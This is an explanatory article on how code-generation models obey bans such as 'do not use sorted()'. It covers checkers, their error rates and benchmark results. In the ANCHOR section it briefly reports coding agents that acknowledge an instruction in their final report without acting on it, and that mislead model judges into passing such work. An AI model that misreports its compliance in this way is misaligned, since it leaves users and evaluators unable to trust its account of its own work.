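# How code-generation models handle negative constraints such as forbidden built-in functions

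## What it means to forbid something in a coding task

People who ask a language model for code often forbid it from using a certain built-in function, library, or language feature, or from changing certain files. Such an instruction is a prohibition, which many researchers call a "negative constraint". A requirement, or positive constraint, states what the code must contain or what the model must do. A violation is a model's failure to follow either kind of instruction.

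A small Python example shows most of the difficulty. Someone asks for a function with the instruction "return the numbers in ascending order; do not use sorted() or list.sort()". Those are Python's two built-in ways to sort a list. Dalke and Hettinger's sorting guide explains that `list.sort()` rearranges the existing list and `sorted()` builds a new one. Below are an answer that breaks the ban, an answer that follows it, and a test for both.

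```python
def with_builtin(numbers):          # breaks the ban
    return sorted(numbers)

def by_hand(numbers):               # keeps the ban
    result = list(numbers)
    for i in range(1, len(result)):
        current = result[i]
        j = i - 1
        while j >= 0 and result[j] > current:
            result[j + 1] = result[j]
            j -= 1
        result[j + 1] = current
    return result

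for f in (with_builtin, by_hand):
    assert f([5, 2, 3, 1]) == [1, 2, 3, 5]
```

The second function is an insertion sort. It takes the numbers one at a time, shifts every larger number before it one place to the right, and puts the current number in the gap. Both functions pass the test and would pass any other test that only compares the returned list with the correct one. To find the violation, a person or program has to inspect the code or trace how it runs. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of coding instructions, includes a similar ban on built-in sorting functions among its sample constraints.

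### Why people set bans

The ban on built-in functions comes from the classroom, where a student who calls `sorted()` doesn't practise writing a sort. *PyBryt* (Pyles, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for automatic feedback on programming assignments and gives the example of a student who should write an insertion sort but calls `sorted()` instead and still passes the unit test. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes a solution to the same problem for Java and Kotlin. The grader records which classes the teacher's solution uses and by default limits students to those, so they can't pass a sorting exercise with Java's built-in sort.

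Outside the classroom, functions are often forbidden for security reasons. Python's `eval()`, for example, takes a string and runs it as code. The official documentation page *Built-in functions* warns that calling it on untrusted input will create vulnerabilities. The page also says that hiding the built-in names from the string gives no protection, because the executed code can still access all of them. Banning `eval()` outright is simpler than trying to restrict what the code can reach.

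Teams also ban things to limit their dependencies, the outside libraries a project must install, or to keep a codebase uniform. Astral's *banned-api (TID251)* documents a check that lets a project ban specific modules and functions. It lists three reasons for doing so: security, company policy on external libraries, and conventions that the language cannot enforce.

Many projects now write rules for coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands over many steps, in text files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. Based on a language model's annotation of the texts, 77.8% of these instruction sets prohibit something, though prohibitions make up only 15.8% of the average project's directives. Of all directives, 74.0% come with no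 reason.

That last figure matters because the reason for a ban often settles its borderline cases. The sorting request, for example, does not mention `numpy.sort()`, from the numerical library NumPy. A teacher would count using it as cheating, but someone who cannot see that a teacher wrote the request would find it harder to tell whether the function is allowed.

### Where a model's defaults come from

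A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In code, as *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out, tokens include keywords, names of variables, punctuation and operators, and a code model amounts to a probability distribution over sequences of them, given the request. Most models build the sequence from left to right. If $c$ is the request and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the answer, then

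$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the procedure repeats with that token added to the text.

A prohibition enters this formula only as part of $c$. It changes the probabilities, but the model can still generate `sorted` at any step unless an outside program blocks the token. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives `sorted` a probability of 0.9 after `return` when the request doesn't forbid it. Adding the ban might lower that probability to 0.01, but it won't lower it to zero.

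The 0.9 comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of existing text and code, and professional Python programmers sort with the built-ins. Developers then train the model on requests paired with suitable answers, a stage called instruction tuning. This stage is the main reason a ban in the request has much effect, though it can also add new tendencies.

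A model's default is what it writes for a task when no instruction steers it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured some defaults in eight models. On Python tasks that called for an external library without naming one, NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. For new projects where speed mattered and the choice of language was open, the models used Python in 58% of cases and Rust in none. The models are old by now (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that time), so the percentages may well have changed. Another finding is probably more durable. When the same models were asked to rank the best tools for a project, their rankings were a weak guide to the tools they used in their code, so learning a model's default requires having it do the task.

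A prohibition or requirement is an against-default rule if it asks for something other than what the model would do unprompted. Only rules of this kind are much of a test of a model's obedience. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) identifies them for coding agents by running tasks again with a rule withheld and recording what the agents do. Where the researchers had no such record, they labelled the rule by judgement. They checked the default because a model can follow a rule by coincidence. For example, a model told to sort a list without `eval()` will comply, but it was never going to use `eval()`. They also leave a rule out of the score when the task gives no occasion to follow or break it.

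The code a model writes by default depends on the task as well as the model. A model asked to "sort this list" will very likely call `sorted()`. If the request is to "show how insertion sort works", it will very likely write loops, which already comply with a ban on `sorted()`.

### Somewhere and everywhere

Python's standard library has a class called `collections.Counter` that counts how often each item occurs. A program meets the requirement "use Counter" if at least one line uses it, but it obeys the prohibition "do not use Counter" only if no line does. If $u_i$ means "line $i$ uses Counter", the requirement is $\exists i\, u_i$ and the prohibition is $\forall i\, \neg u_i$.

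Computer scientists use two related terms to describe how running programs behave. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) defines a safety specification as one under which nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness specification as one under which something good eventually happens. A program breaks a safety specification after a finite number of steps, and according to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), no future can turn the bad action into a good one. This applies only loosely to written code, which can be corrected before it is submitted. If a ban covers what the file contains, a model that drafts a call to `sorted()` and deletes it before handing in the file has complied. An agent that deletes a user's file against instructions may be unable to undo the deletion.

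The everywhere condition has an arithmetic cost. Say a program offers 50 places where the banned thing would fit, and at each of them the model has a 1% chance of slipping, independently of the others. The ban survives with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

If a program has 50 places where a forbidden function could appear, and the model's choices are independent, a model that avoids the function 99% of the time at each place will still break the ban in about two programs out of five. To obey the ban in 95% of programs, it would need to reduce the chance of a slip at each place to about 0.1%. Repetition makes a requirement easier to meet, because one use is enough. If a model is required to use Counter and has a 5% chance of doing so at each of 50 places, the program contains it at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 0.92.

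The assumption of independence is usually wrong. A model that has started writing an insertion sort has little reason to call `sorted()` three lines later. If a single decision at the outset settled all 50 places, the model would obey the ban 99% of the time, so real cases presumably fall between that and the 61% implied by independence. The number of places also depends on the ban. `sorted()` fits naturally in one or two spots in a sorting function, while an f-string (Python's shorthand for putting values into text) could appear in nearly every line that prints something.

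Whether an instruction must hold somewhere or everywhere also doesn't depend entirely on whether it is worded positively or negatively. "Give every function a comment" is a positive requirement that must hold everywhere. This complicates any comparison between positive and negative instructions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, distinguishes commission rules, under which a model must produce something, from omission rules, under which it must suppress something it would produce by default. One commission rule requires an incident number in every response, and one omission rule bans bullet points. The model needs to include the incident number only once per response, but it must follow the ban on every line. If models do worse on the ban, its negative wording may have little to do with it. Omission rules, by this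 definition, also always oppose a model's defaults, which is another possible cause.

### Doing nothing and doing it another way

Under the definition of safety in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. Some bans on models are similar inaction bans, which the model can satisfy by leaving things alone. "Do not touch other files" is one example, and obeying it doesn't hinder a task that lies in one file.

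"Sort without the sort function" is a substitution ban. An empty function would obey it, but the caller still needs a sorted list, so the model has to find another method and implement it correctly. In the example, that takes nine lines instead of one, and any of them could contain an ordinary bug. Pyles and colleagues show a typical one, an insertion sort whose outer loop stops one element short. The model may therefore fail by using the forbidden function and passing the tests, or by avoiding it and failing them. Scoring only by passed tests counts the first failure as a success and gives no credit for obeying the ban in the second.

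The same words can set either kind of ban, depending on the task. "Add no new dependencies" requires only restraint if the standard library already does the job, but it becomes a substitution ban when the usual solution is a package. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) gives an example from web programming, where the model must build drag-and-drop without the library react-dnd. That instruction also names the substitute, the browser's native interface, so the model doesn't have to find one.

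### Misreading, forgetting, overriding

When a model breaks a ban, the code alone seldom shows why. The violation has at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

Tang forbade `urllib`, a Python package for working with web addresses, and told the model to use a raw network socket. The model connected through a socket but parsed the address with `urllib.parse`, which violates the rule as written. It may have misread the ban, and a person who thought the ban covered only network requests might have done the same. Tang also acknowledges that banning a whole package may be more error-prone than banning one function. Clearer wording ought to help in such cases.

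A model may also break a rule because the rule's influence weakened as the work went on. In Gamage's scripted debugging conversations, some models followed a formatting ban early on, which they would not have done if they had misread it, but broke it more and more often later. Restating the rule soon enough restored compliance.

The remaining possibility is that the model has the rule available, reads it correctly, and writes what it forbids anyway. Tang reports models that state a constraint correctly in their plan and then violate it in the code, and calls this a gap between understanding and execution. It is doubtful whether these models violate the constraint knowingly. A correct statement in the plan shows that the model produced the rule once, but not that it considered the rule when `sorted` became the most likely next token. A comment in the code such as "using sorted() here because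 it is faster" would be better evidence of a deliberate override.

### What could make a prohibition fail

Suppose that models do break bans often enough to matter. The cause could be that bans are negative, that they oppose defaults, or that they arrive in a crowd of other instructions. The sorting request cannot separate the first two, since it is a prohibition and also asks for something the model would not normally write. Separating them takes instructions of all four kinds:

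| | Agrees with the default | Opposes the default |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition** | Do not use `eval()` | Do not use `sorted()` or `list.sort()` |
| **Requirement** | Return a list | Use insertion sort |

If negative wording causes the failures, models should do clearly worse in the upper right cell than in the lower right one, and changing "do not use sorted()" to "write the sort with your own loops" should help. If defaults cause them, models should do badly in both right cells and well in both left cells. *IFEvalCode* (2025), another benchmark of coding instructions, hints at the second explanation. It groups "no recursion" and "use list comprehension", a ban and a requirement, in the same cluster of difficult constraints, and attributes some of the hardest cases to conflict with what models generate by default. But it interprets the failures after the fact, without testing the models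 with the rule removed.

Long lists of rules lower some scores automatically, so a lower score isn't enough to support the third explanation, crowding. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, it follows all of 7 rules in about 70% of tasks and all of 30 rules in about 21%. The longer list gives the model more ways to fail without making any rule harder to follow. Crowding is a real cause only if the compliance rate for the same rule, say the ban on `sorted()`, drops when other rules are added to the request.

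## How a broken prohibition is detected

A unit test only compares a function's results with the right answers, so it cannot reveal a broken ban, as the sorting example showed. It can miss a broken requirement for the same reason. In an example from *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the task is to compute Fibonacci numbers with a `for` loop, but a recursive answer passes as well as one that uses a loop. Running time offers a hint in the sorting case, because a sort written in Python is much slower than `sorted()` on a long list, but many other things can also slow a program down.

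Detecting violations is the job of a separate program, called a checker.

### Text search

The simplest checker searches the answer for the strings `sorted` and `.sort(`. This takes one line of code and works in any programming language. But it also flags the comment `# no sorted() here` and a variable named `sorted_list`, and code that complies with the ban may well contain both.

A stricter pattern could require an opening bracket straight after `sorted`. It would no longer flag the variable but would still flag the comment. It would also miss a real violation that the looser pattern catches, where the code creates an alias with `s = sorted` and then sorts the list with `s(numbers)`.

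### Walking the syntax tree

Python can parse a program into a syntax tree, in which every call, name and assignment is a separate node. Comments disappear during parsing, and a piece of quoted text becomes a single string node. This checker uses Python's own parser:

```python
import ast

def find_sort_calls(source):
    hits = []
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
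            f = node.func
            if isinstance(f, ast.Name) and f.id == "sorted":
                hits.append((node.lineno, "sorted()"))
            elif isinstance(f, ast.Attribute) and f.attr == "sort":
                hits.append((node.lineno, ".sort()"))
    return hits
```

The loop visits every node and keeps only the calls. It records a line if the call is to the bare name `sorted` or to anything ending in `.sort`. It flags `with_builtin` from the earlier example but not `by_hand`. The comment and `sorted_list` don't trigger a match.

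A check that looks only for calls to `sorted` misses an alias such as `s = sorted`, because the call then goes to `s`. Searching for every use of the name `sorted` would fix that, but would add false alarms when a model names a local variable `sorted`. Both checks raise a false alarm when a model gives that name to its own insertion sort. To avoid these alarms, the checker must work out where each name was defined, which is easy to get wrong. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 syntax-tree checks on model-written code, one of which raised false security warnings because it did not recognise names defined in nested helper functions.

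The checker flags `numpy.sort(numbers)` because the syntax tree records an attribute named `sort` but not what kind of object it belongs to. It misses the same function if the model writes `from numpy import sort` and then `sort(numbers)`. It also misses a helper imported from another module, even one that only calls `sorted()`. Running the checker on every file the model wrote would catch some of these helpers, but not those in installed libraries.

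Python code can also call a forbidden method indirectly, as in `getattr(numbers, "sort")()`, which looks the method up by a string. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a syntax-tree guard that blocks such calls by banning `getattr`, `eval` and similar functions, along with lists of imports and attributes. It allows `eval` for mathematical tasks because the programs need it to parse expressions. Blocking dangerous code requires bans this strict, but in a test of whether a model follows its constraints, they would mostly add prohibitions that the model was never given.

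### Tracing calls at run time

Python's `sys.setprofile` installs a function that runs at every call, including calls to built-ins, and receives the function object and the location of the call. Calling `sorted` through an alias such as `s` does not hide it, because both names refer to the same object. The trace also shows whether a `sort` method belongs to a list or a NumPy array, and it includes calls made inside other modules.

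Runtime tracing covers only the code that runs. If an answer uses `sorted()` only for lists of more than a thousand items and the tests contain lists of four, the trace misses the call. The standard library also calls sorting functions internally, so someone has to decide which callers count.

The table compares the methods on six pieces of code. The trace here counts every caller.

| Code in the answer | Text search for `sorted` and `.sort(` | Syntax-tree checker | Run-time trace |
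|---|---|---|---|
| `# no sorted() here` | flags | passes | passes |
| `sorted_list = []` | flags | passes | passes |
| `s = sorted`, then `s(numbers)` | flags | passes | flags |
| `numpy.sort(numbers)` | flags | flags | passes |
| imported helper that calls `sorted()` | passes | passes | flags |
| `heapq.nsmallest(len(numbers), numbers)` | passes | passes | flags |

### Disputes about what the ban means

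`heapq.nsmallest` is a standard-library function that returns the *n* smallest items of a list in order. If *n* is the length of the list, it returns the whole list sorted. The trace flags it because the standard version of Python does this by calling `sorted()` internally.

Whether the answer breaks the ban depends on how the ban is worded. The answer complies with a literal reading of "do not use sorted() or list.sort()", since the model's own code uses neither. Gunnu and colleagues word their sample constraint differently, as "without using any built-in sorting functions". Under that wording, the verdict depends on whether "built-in" covers everything that ships with Python, and on whether a function for picking out the smallest items counts as a sorting function when it picks out all of them. A better checker can't settle these questions, though a teacher would presumably say yes to both.

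The measured violation rate can depend heavily on how a ban is interpreted. Under Tang's ban on `urllib`, every run used `urllib.parse`, so the violation rate is 100% if the ban covers the whole package and zero if it covers only network requests.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses the term "instruction–verifier mismatch" for a check that tests something the instruction does not specify or rejects solutions the instruction permits. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checkers generated by coding agents, reports that 16 of them wrongly rejected solutions because they imposed conditions the task never set. One checker identified office items with a keyword list that omitted headphones, so it rejected all nine valid solutions to its task. A list of forbidden sorting functions can fail in the same way.

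### An audit of one scorer

Tang documents how much checker errors changed one study's results. A scorer based on pattern matching made 1,482 checks on model-written code and at first reported 73 failures. Six disappeared when Tang fixed a rule that misclassified the creation of empty containers. A review of the remaining 67 then found 20 more false alarms, which came from five bugs:

- The scorer matched keywords inside comments.
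- It confused variable names with module names.
- It matched the names of CSS classes, which are labels for styling web pages, too broadly.
- Its list of permitted standard-library modules had gaps.
- It matched patterns case-sensitively where it should not have.

That left 47 failures, and a separate scorer implemented by Google's Gemini model gave the same count. The paper is inconsistent about who did the review, attributing it to the author in one passage and to four language models in another.

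The failure rate fell from 4.9% to 3.2%, so more than a third of the original failures were scoring errors. Five of the remaining 47 failures are also doubtful because they come from a task with conflicting rules. One rule required a kind of styling that needs a separate file, and another required everything to be in a single file.

The audit was also uneven, covering every flagged failure but only 30 of the 1,415 passes. Tang mentions no missed violations among those 30, but even if there were none, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would mean well over a hundred missed violations. An audit like this can correct an overestimated violation rate but has little power to correct an underestimated one.

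### What checker errors do to a published rate

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of errors by a model judge, and it holds for any checker. Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $s$ the share of violations that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of compliant answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

$$r = v s + (1 - v) f.$$

Suppose the checker catches every violation but wrongly flags 2% of compliant answers. A true violation rate of 50% would be reported as 51%, a negligible difference, but a true rate of 3% would be reported as 4.9%. If one model breaks the ban in 1% of answers and another in 3%, their reported rates will be about 3.0% and 4.9%, so a threefold difference will look less than twofold. As models get better at obeying bans, checker errors will make up a larger share of reported violations.

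False alarms may also be more common when a function is banned, because a model has little reason to write `# no sorted() here` unless someone has banned `sorted()`. Many of the extra violations that a checker finds by matching comments will therefore be in answers that obey the ban.

In principle the error is correctable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends adjusting the raw score for the judge's two error rates. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

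$$v = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

A checker's error rates must come from a sample that people have labelled, and when violations are rare, that sample must be large. If a checker wrongly flags 2 of 100 compliant answers, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. With a reported violation rate of 4.9%, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 5%.

### Model judges

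Bans on named functions rarely need a model judge. Zhong and colleagues check all 30 of their coding instructions with fixed rules, using linters (programs that look for style faults and suspicious patterns) where a suitable linter rule exists, and syntax trees or text patterns elsewhere. A model judge is useful when there is no pattern to search for. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns a project's written rules into automatic checks. The system converts rules about source code into syntax-tree queries and leaves broad design principles to a language model. A language model also decides which rule goes where, so it can make a mistake before any code is checked.

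CIFE, the benchmark by Gunnu and colleagues, uses GPT-4o-mini to judge every constraint, including its ban on built-in sorting. The judge receives the task, the constraints and the code, and returns a reason and a verdict for each constraint. Two professional developers checked a random subset of the verdicts. CIFE reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.84 between the developers and 0.83 between the judge and the developers, so the judge agreed with the developers about as well as they agreed with each other.

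That is a good result, but the paper does not give the subset's size or separate figures for each kind of constraint, so it is hard to tell how well the judge handles bans. GPT-4o-mini also generated many of the constraints and helped filter them, which may have favoured constraints it can judge easily.

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents, provides the breakdown that CIFE lacks. Five senior engineers labelled 480 items, and kappa between their majority verdict and the judge was 0.78 overall, 0.86 on items that a fixed rule could have decided without a judge, and 0.69 on items about the order or priority of instructions. The judge was often too lenient. In 41% of its disagreements with the engineers, it had passed work that met only part of a condition, and in another 19% the agent had acknowledged the instruction in its report without acting on it. A comment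 such as "implemented without sorted()" might similarly lead a judge to pass code that breaks the prohibition, whereas a text search for `sorted` would count the comment itself as a violation.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant answers, its kappa is 0.88 when half the answers are violations but 0.70 when 3% are. A kappa measured on one set of answers therefore doesn't apply to a set with a different violation rate.

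Judges can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models pairs of correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its requirement. In one set, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. Of the explanations for wrong rejections, 14% cited a requirement that did not exist. The models are old now, and judging whether code works leaves far more room for imagined faults than checking for a banned `sorted()` does. On the narrower question of whether code broke a rule, Tang found the opposite tendency. When an Opus model auditing the code disagreed with the scorer, it was too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times.

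The true rate may be higher or lower than the one a model judge gives. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), summarising earlier work on code judges, reports that their decisions are sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt wording.

### Testing the measurement

Measuring violations reliably starts with a written definition of the ban. For the sorting request, it might read, "The submitted code must not call `sorted` or a list's `sort` method under any name; library functions that sort internally are allowed." This definition permits `heapq.nsmallest`, so the trace should ignore calls made from inside the library. The model needs to receive the same definition. In *Multi-step SWE*, the few checks that inspect source code enforce only rules that the instruction states explicitly.

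The checker itself then needs testing on code whose correct verdict is known. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested nine syntax-tree checkers on eleven known-bad and eleven known-good samples before generating any code for the study. Dhuri found two defects in the checkers during development and kept both cases as permanent tests. Dhuri later reviewed 18 of the study's 171 findings by hand and judged all of them correct. This is some evidence that false alarms are uncommon, but the sample is small and doesn't measure missed violations. Dhuri deliberately accepted more misses so that each finding would be easy to defend.

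*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) reports a similar test of a checker for the handoff notes that coding agents write. On 133 prepared cases, the checker accepted all 30 valid notes and rejected all 93 invalid ones, including a note one word over the 180-word limit. It returned "unresolved" for the other ten, which lacked the necessary evidence. "Unresolved" would also be the right verdict for `heapq.nsmallest` if the definition of the ban had not specified whether it was forbidden.

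The violation rate needs a baseline, which is how often the forbidden thing appears when nothing forbids it. If 5% of answers use `sorted()` despite a ban, the ban had a large effect compared with a baseline of 90%, but almost none compared with 6%. Dhuri ran 50 tasks on five models, with and without a preamble of rules about matters such as money, dates and passwords. The checkers reported 148 findings in the 250 answers written without the rules and 23 in the 250 written with them. But two tasks, whose wording already drew attention to time zones, produced no findings in either condition. A study that used only those two tasks, and only with the rules, would have reported perfect compliance even though the models did just as well without the rules.

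## Benchmarks that mix prohibitions with other instructions

Most published figures on whether models follow coding instructions come from benchmarks that mix prohibitions with requirements. In a typical task, the model must write a program under several constraints, such as "use the collections module", "comment each function" and "do not use built-in sorting functions". The benchmark scores whether the program works and how many of the constraints it meets.

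CIFE, a benchmark by Gunnu and colleagues, has 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. The tasks come from four existing datasets, which include real conversations with language models and problems that need several outside libraries. The constraints fall into 13 categories, including security, performance, documentation and library use. Gunnu and colleagues worked the constraints into the text of each task and gave the tasks to 14 models.

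### Partial and strict compliance

CIFE has two compliance scores. Suppose there are $N$ tasks, task $i$ has $k_i$ constraints, and the model's answer meets $m_i$ of them. Then

$$\text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{m_1}{k_1} + \dots + \frac{m_N}{k_N}\right), \qquad \text{strict} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } m_i = k_i}{N}.$$

An answer that meets six of its seven constraints earns 6/7 of a point towards the partial score and nothing towards the strict one.

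GPT-4o scored 92.4% on partial compliance and 65.6% on strict compliance. The best model, o3-mini, scored 96.7% and 84.0%, while Granite-3.1-2B, a small IBM model, scored 69.1% and 17.7%. The paper's abstract says strong models exceed 90% partial compliance but reach only 39% to 66% strict compliance. That range doesn't match the full results, where the six models above 90% partial compliance have strict scores between 59% and 84%.

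Much of the gap is the arithmetic of long lists again. At 90% per constraint, a model with independent failures meets all seven with probability

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48.$$

To meet all seven in 95% of tasks, it would have to meet each one about 99.3% of the time.

Two newer benchmarks of coding agents show an even wider gap. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 software projects in which a user sends about seven messages in turn, with about 13 constraints to check after each message. It tested 11 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The best, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints but met all of them in only 12.7% of turns. ANCHOR (Zhu and colleagues) has 358 tasks with 2,836 constraints, about eight per task. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 running in an agent called Cline, met 70.1% of the constraints but passed every check in 19.0% of tasks.

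The table compares these strict scores with what independent failures would produce.

| Benchmark and model | Constraints | Partial score | Strict score if failures were independent | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFE, o3-mini | about 7 | 96.7% | 79% | 84.0% |
| CIFE, GPT-4o | about 7 | 92.4% | 58% | 65.6% |
| CIFE, Granite-3.1-2B | about 7 | 69.1% | 8% | 17.7% |
| MTAC-IFBench, GLM-5.2 | about 13 | 80.4% | 6% | 12.7% |
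| ANCHOR, Claude Opus 4.8 | about 8 | 70.1% | 6% | 19.0% |

The actual score is higher in every row. One likely reason is that a bad answer to a hard task often breaks several constraints at once, so more of the other answers break none. Another is that the number of constraints varies, and tasks with fewer constraints are easier to pass completely.

The rows cannot be used to measure progress over time. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 are much newer than GPT-4o, but they had to follow constraints on the order of work, tool use and the final report that do not arise when a model writes a single program.

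### Compliance and working code

*IFEvalCode* scores correctness and compliance separately. Six computer science graduates prepared 810 questions in eight programming languages, each in an English and a Chinese version. Each question has one program that runs the answer on test cases and another that checks for constraint violations. On the English questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct code 38.5% of the time and passed the instruction check 22.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 36.8% and 23.0%. The paper concludes that models are far better at writing correct code than at following instructions about it.

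That comparison is a little unfair, because code passes the instruction check only if it meets all of a question's constraints. The paper's text gives an average of three constraints per question, but a table apparently gives five. If failures were independent, a model that scored 23% would follow each constraint about 61% of the time with three constraints, or 75% with five. In some languages, the instruction score is also higher than the correctness score. On shell scripts, GPT-4o wrote correct code for 32% of questions and passed the instruction check on 44%.

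Both scores are low partly because the annotators removed questions that half of a group of models could answer. In the English results, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini have identical scores in all eight languages, which is probably a copying error.

Gunnu and colleagues combine the two scores into one, the share of answers that are completely correct and also meet every constraint. GPT-4o scored 47.9%. Since 65.6% of its answers met every constraint, roughly a quarter of those compliant answers were not completely correct. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about half of the compliant answers were not completely correct. These figures depend on GPT-4o-mini, which judged correctness by reading the code without running it.

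An answer that obeys its constraints but doesn't work is what one would expect from a difficult substitution ban, where the model must replace a familiar tool with its own code. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *ARBench*, made such bans the basis of a whole benchmark. It has 300 machine-learning tasks, each of which limits the packages that the answer may use. One task asks for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, "only with NumPy". The library scikit-learn would do this with a ready-made class. Without it, the model has to write out the formula

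$$\theta = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $X$ holds the input data, $y$ the values to predict, and $\theta$ the coefficients of the line.

Before testing an answer, the researchers replace forbidden imports with the permitted ones, so code that relies on scikit-learn fails. The best model, o4-mini, passed 66.3% of tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 65.0%. On the hard tasks, no model on the leaderboard reached 30% in either half of the benchmark.

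These scores don't show how often models broke the ban, because a failed test may mean that the model used scikit-learn anyway or that it obeyed the ban and wrote a faulty regression. An answer that imported scikit-learn but never used it would still pass. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak algorithmic reasoning and describe mistakes in data types, numerical stability and control flow, but they don't count forbidden imports. They also don't report how the models do on the same tasks with the libraries allowed, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from the ban.

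Zhu and colleagues measured how many tasks 14 combinations of model and agent software completed with and without the constraints. Adding the constraints raised the completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with gains for some systems and losses for others. They point out that this doesn't prove the constraints were easy to satisfy, because an agent can complete a task while ignoring them.

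### Which kinds of constraint fail

In CIFE, models did worst on constraints about security and performance, and better on those about input/output and error handling. The ban on built-in sorting functions is the paper's example of a constraint in another category, code structure, but Gunnu and colleagues give no separate result for it. They also don't analyse how or why models broke bans.

The closest they come is an example from the security category. The model was asked to write code that registers new users of a website and stores their passwords as bcrypt hashes, a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, and "never in plaintext". Its code stored the passwords in plaintext. The same line broke both a requirement and a prohibition, so the example doesn't show which kind of wording works better.

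*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, which is better suited to comparing kinds of constraint. Of its 2,021 tasks, 1,526 have only one constraint, so a low score on those can't be due to having to follow many constraints at once. GPT-4-Turbo generated the tasks from samples of open-source code, and people reviewed them. The constraints belong to 27 types in nine categories. Fixed rules check 16 of the types, and a language model judges the other 11.

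Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average of the six models tested, at 63.0%, and Qwen3-1.7B the lowest, at 44.8%. The differences between categories were larger:

| Category | Sample constraint | Highest model score | Lowest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code context | use a method from the code supplied | 81.7% | 60.0% |
| Environment | use the pandas library | 78.9% | 66.9% |
| Scenario | write for an algorithm competition | 76.7% | 28.3% |
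| Exemplar | follow the example code | 75.4% | 33.8% |
| Algorithm | use dynamic programming | 69.7% | 42.4% |
| Code quality | make the code readable | 67.0% | 2.0% |
| Coding style | use snake_case for variables | 60.6% | 43.8% |
| Data structure | use a binary search tree | 55.2% | 41.8% |
| Interface | return a list | 51.7% | 39.9% |

The paper's explanation is that models handle explicit constraints well and abstract ones badly, but the table only partly supports this. Code quality has the lowest average, mainly because the two small models almost never satisfied the judge. For the larger models, the interface and data-structure categories were among the hardest, even though an instruction like "return a list" is very explicit. A success rate near 50% on such simple rules may partly reflect checker errors, since the automatic checks had to cover 14 programming languages.

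A ban on a function or library would naturally belong in the environment category, but the sample constraints there all require using something, such as pandas or a certain string function. Models followed these fairly well, but we can't infer from this how they would respond to "do not use pandas", especially on a task where they would normally choose it.

Wen and colleagues found a similar spread among newer models. Agents were nearly perfect on file encoding and location but did badly on exact quantities and on coordinating several steps. The benchmark includes banned words, but its keyword category combines them with required words, so a single score for that category could hide a large difference between the two.

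### Adding more constraints

Strict compliance almost always falls as a list of constraints grows. Gunnu and colleagues report such a fall, which is steep for weak models and slower for o3-mini. This fall alone isn't evidence of crowding, which would also lower compliance with each individual constraint.

*MultiCodeIF* includes 495 tasks built by adding one constraint at a time, up to four. The paper's abstract reports that success drops from 54.5% with a single constraint to 18.8% with several. These figures are GPT-4o's strict scores on data-structure constraints alone. Its partial score on the same tasks dropped much less, from 54.5% to 42.4%.

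If GPT-4o had met each of four constraints independently 42.4% of the time, it would have met all four in 3% of tasks. It met all four about six times as often, probably because the constraints were closely related. For example, a model that builds the stack it was asked for is also likely to use the stack operations that the next constraint requires. Crowding might explain the 12-point fall in the partial score, but the constraints added later may have been harder than the first.

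A fairer test uses the same constraints in lists of different lengths. *CodeConstraints*, a dataset described in *IntentCoding* (2026), partly does this. Its 500 problems combine two, three or four constraints drawn from four basic types. But a program counts as correct only if it meets every constraint, so measured accuracy would fall as constraints were added even if no constraint became harder to follow.

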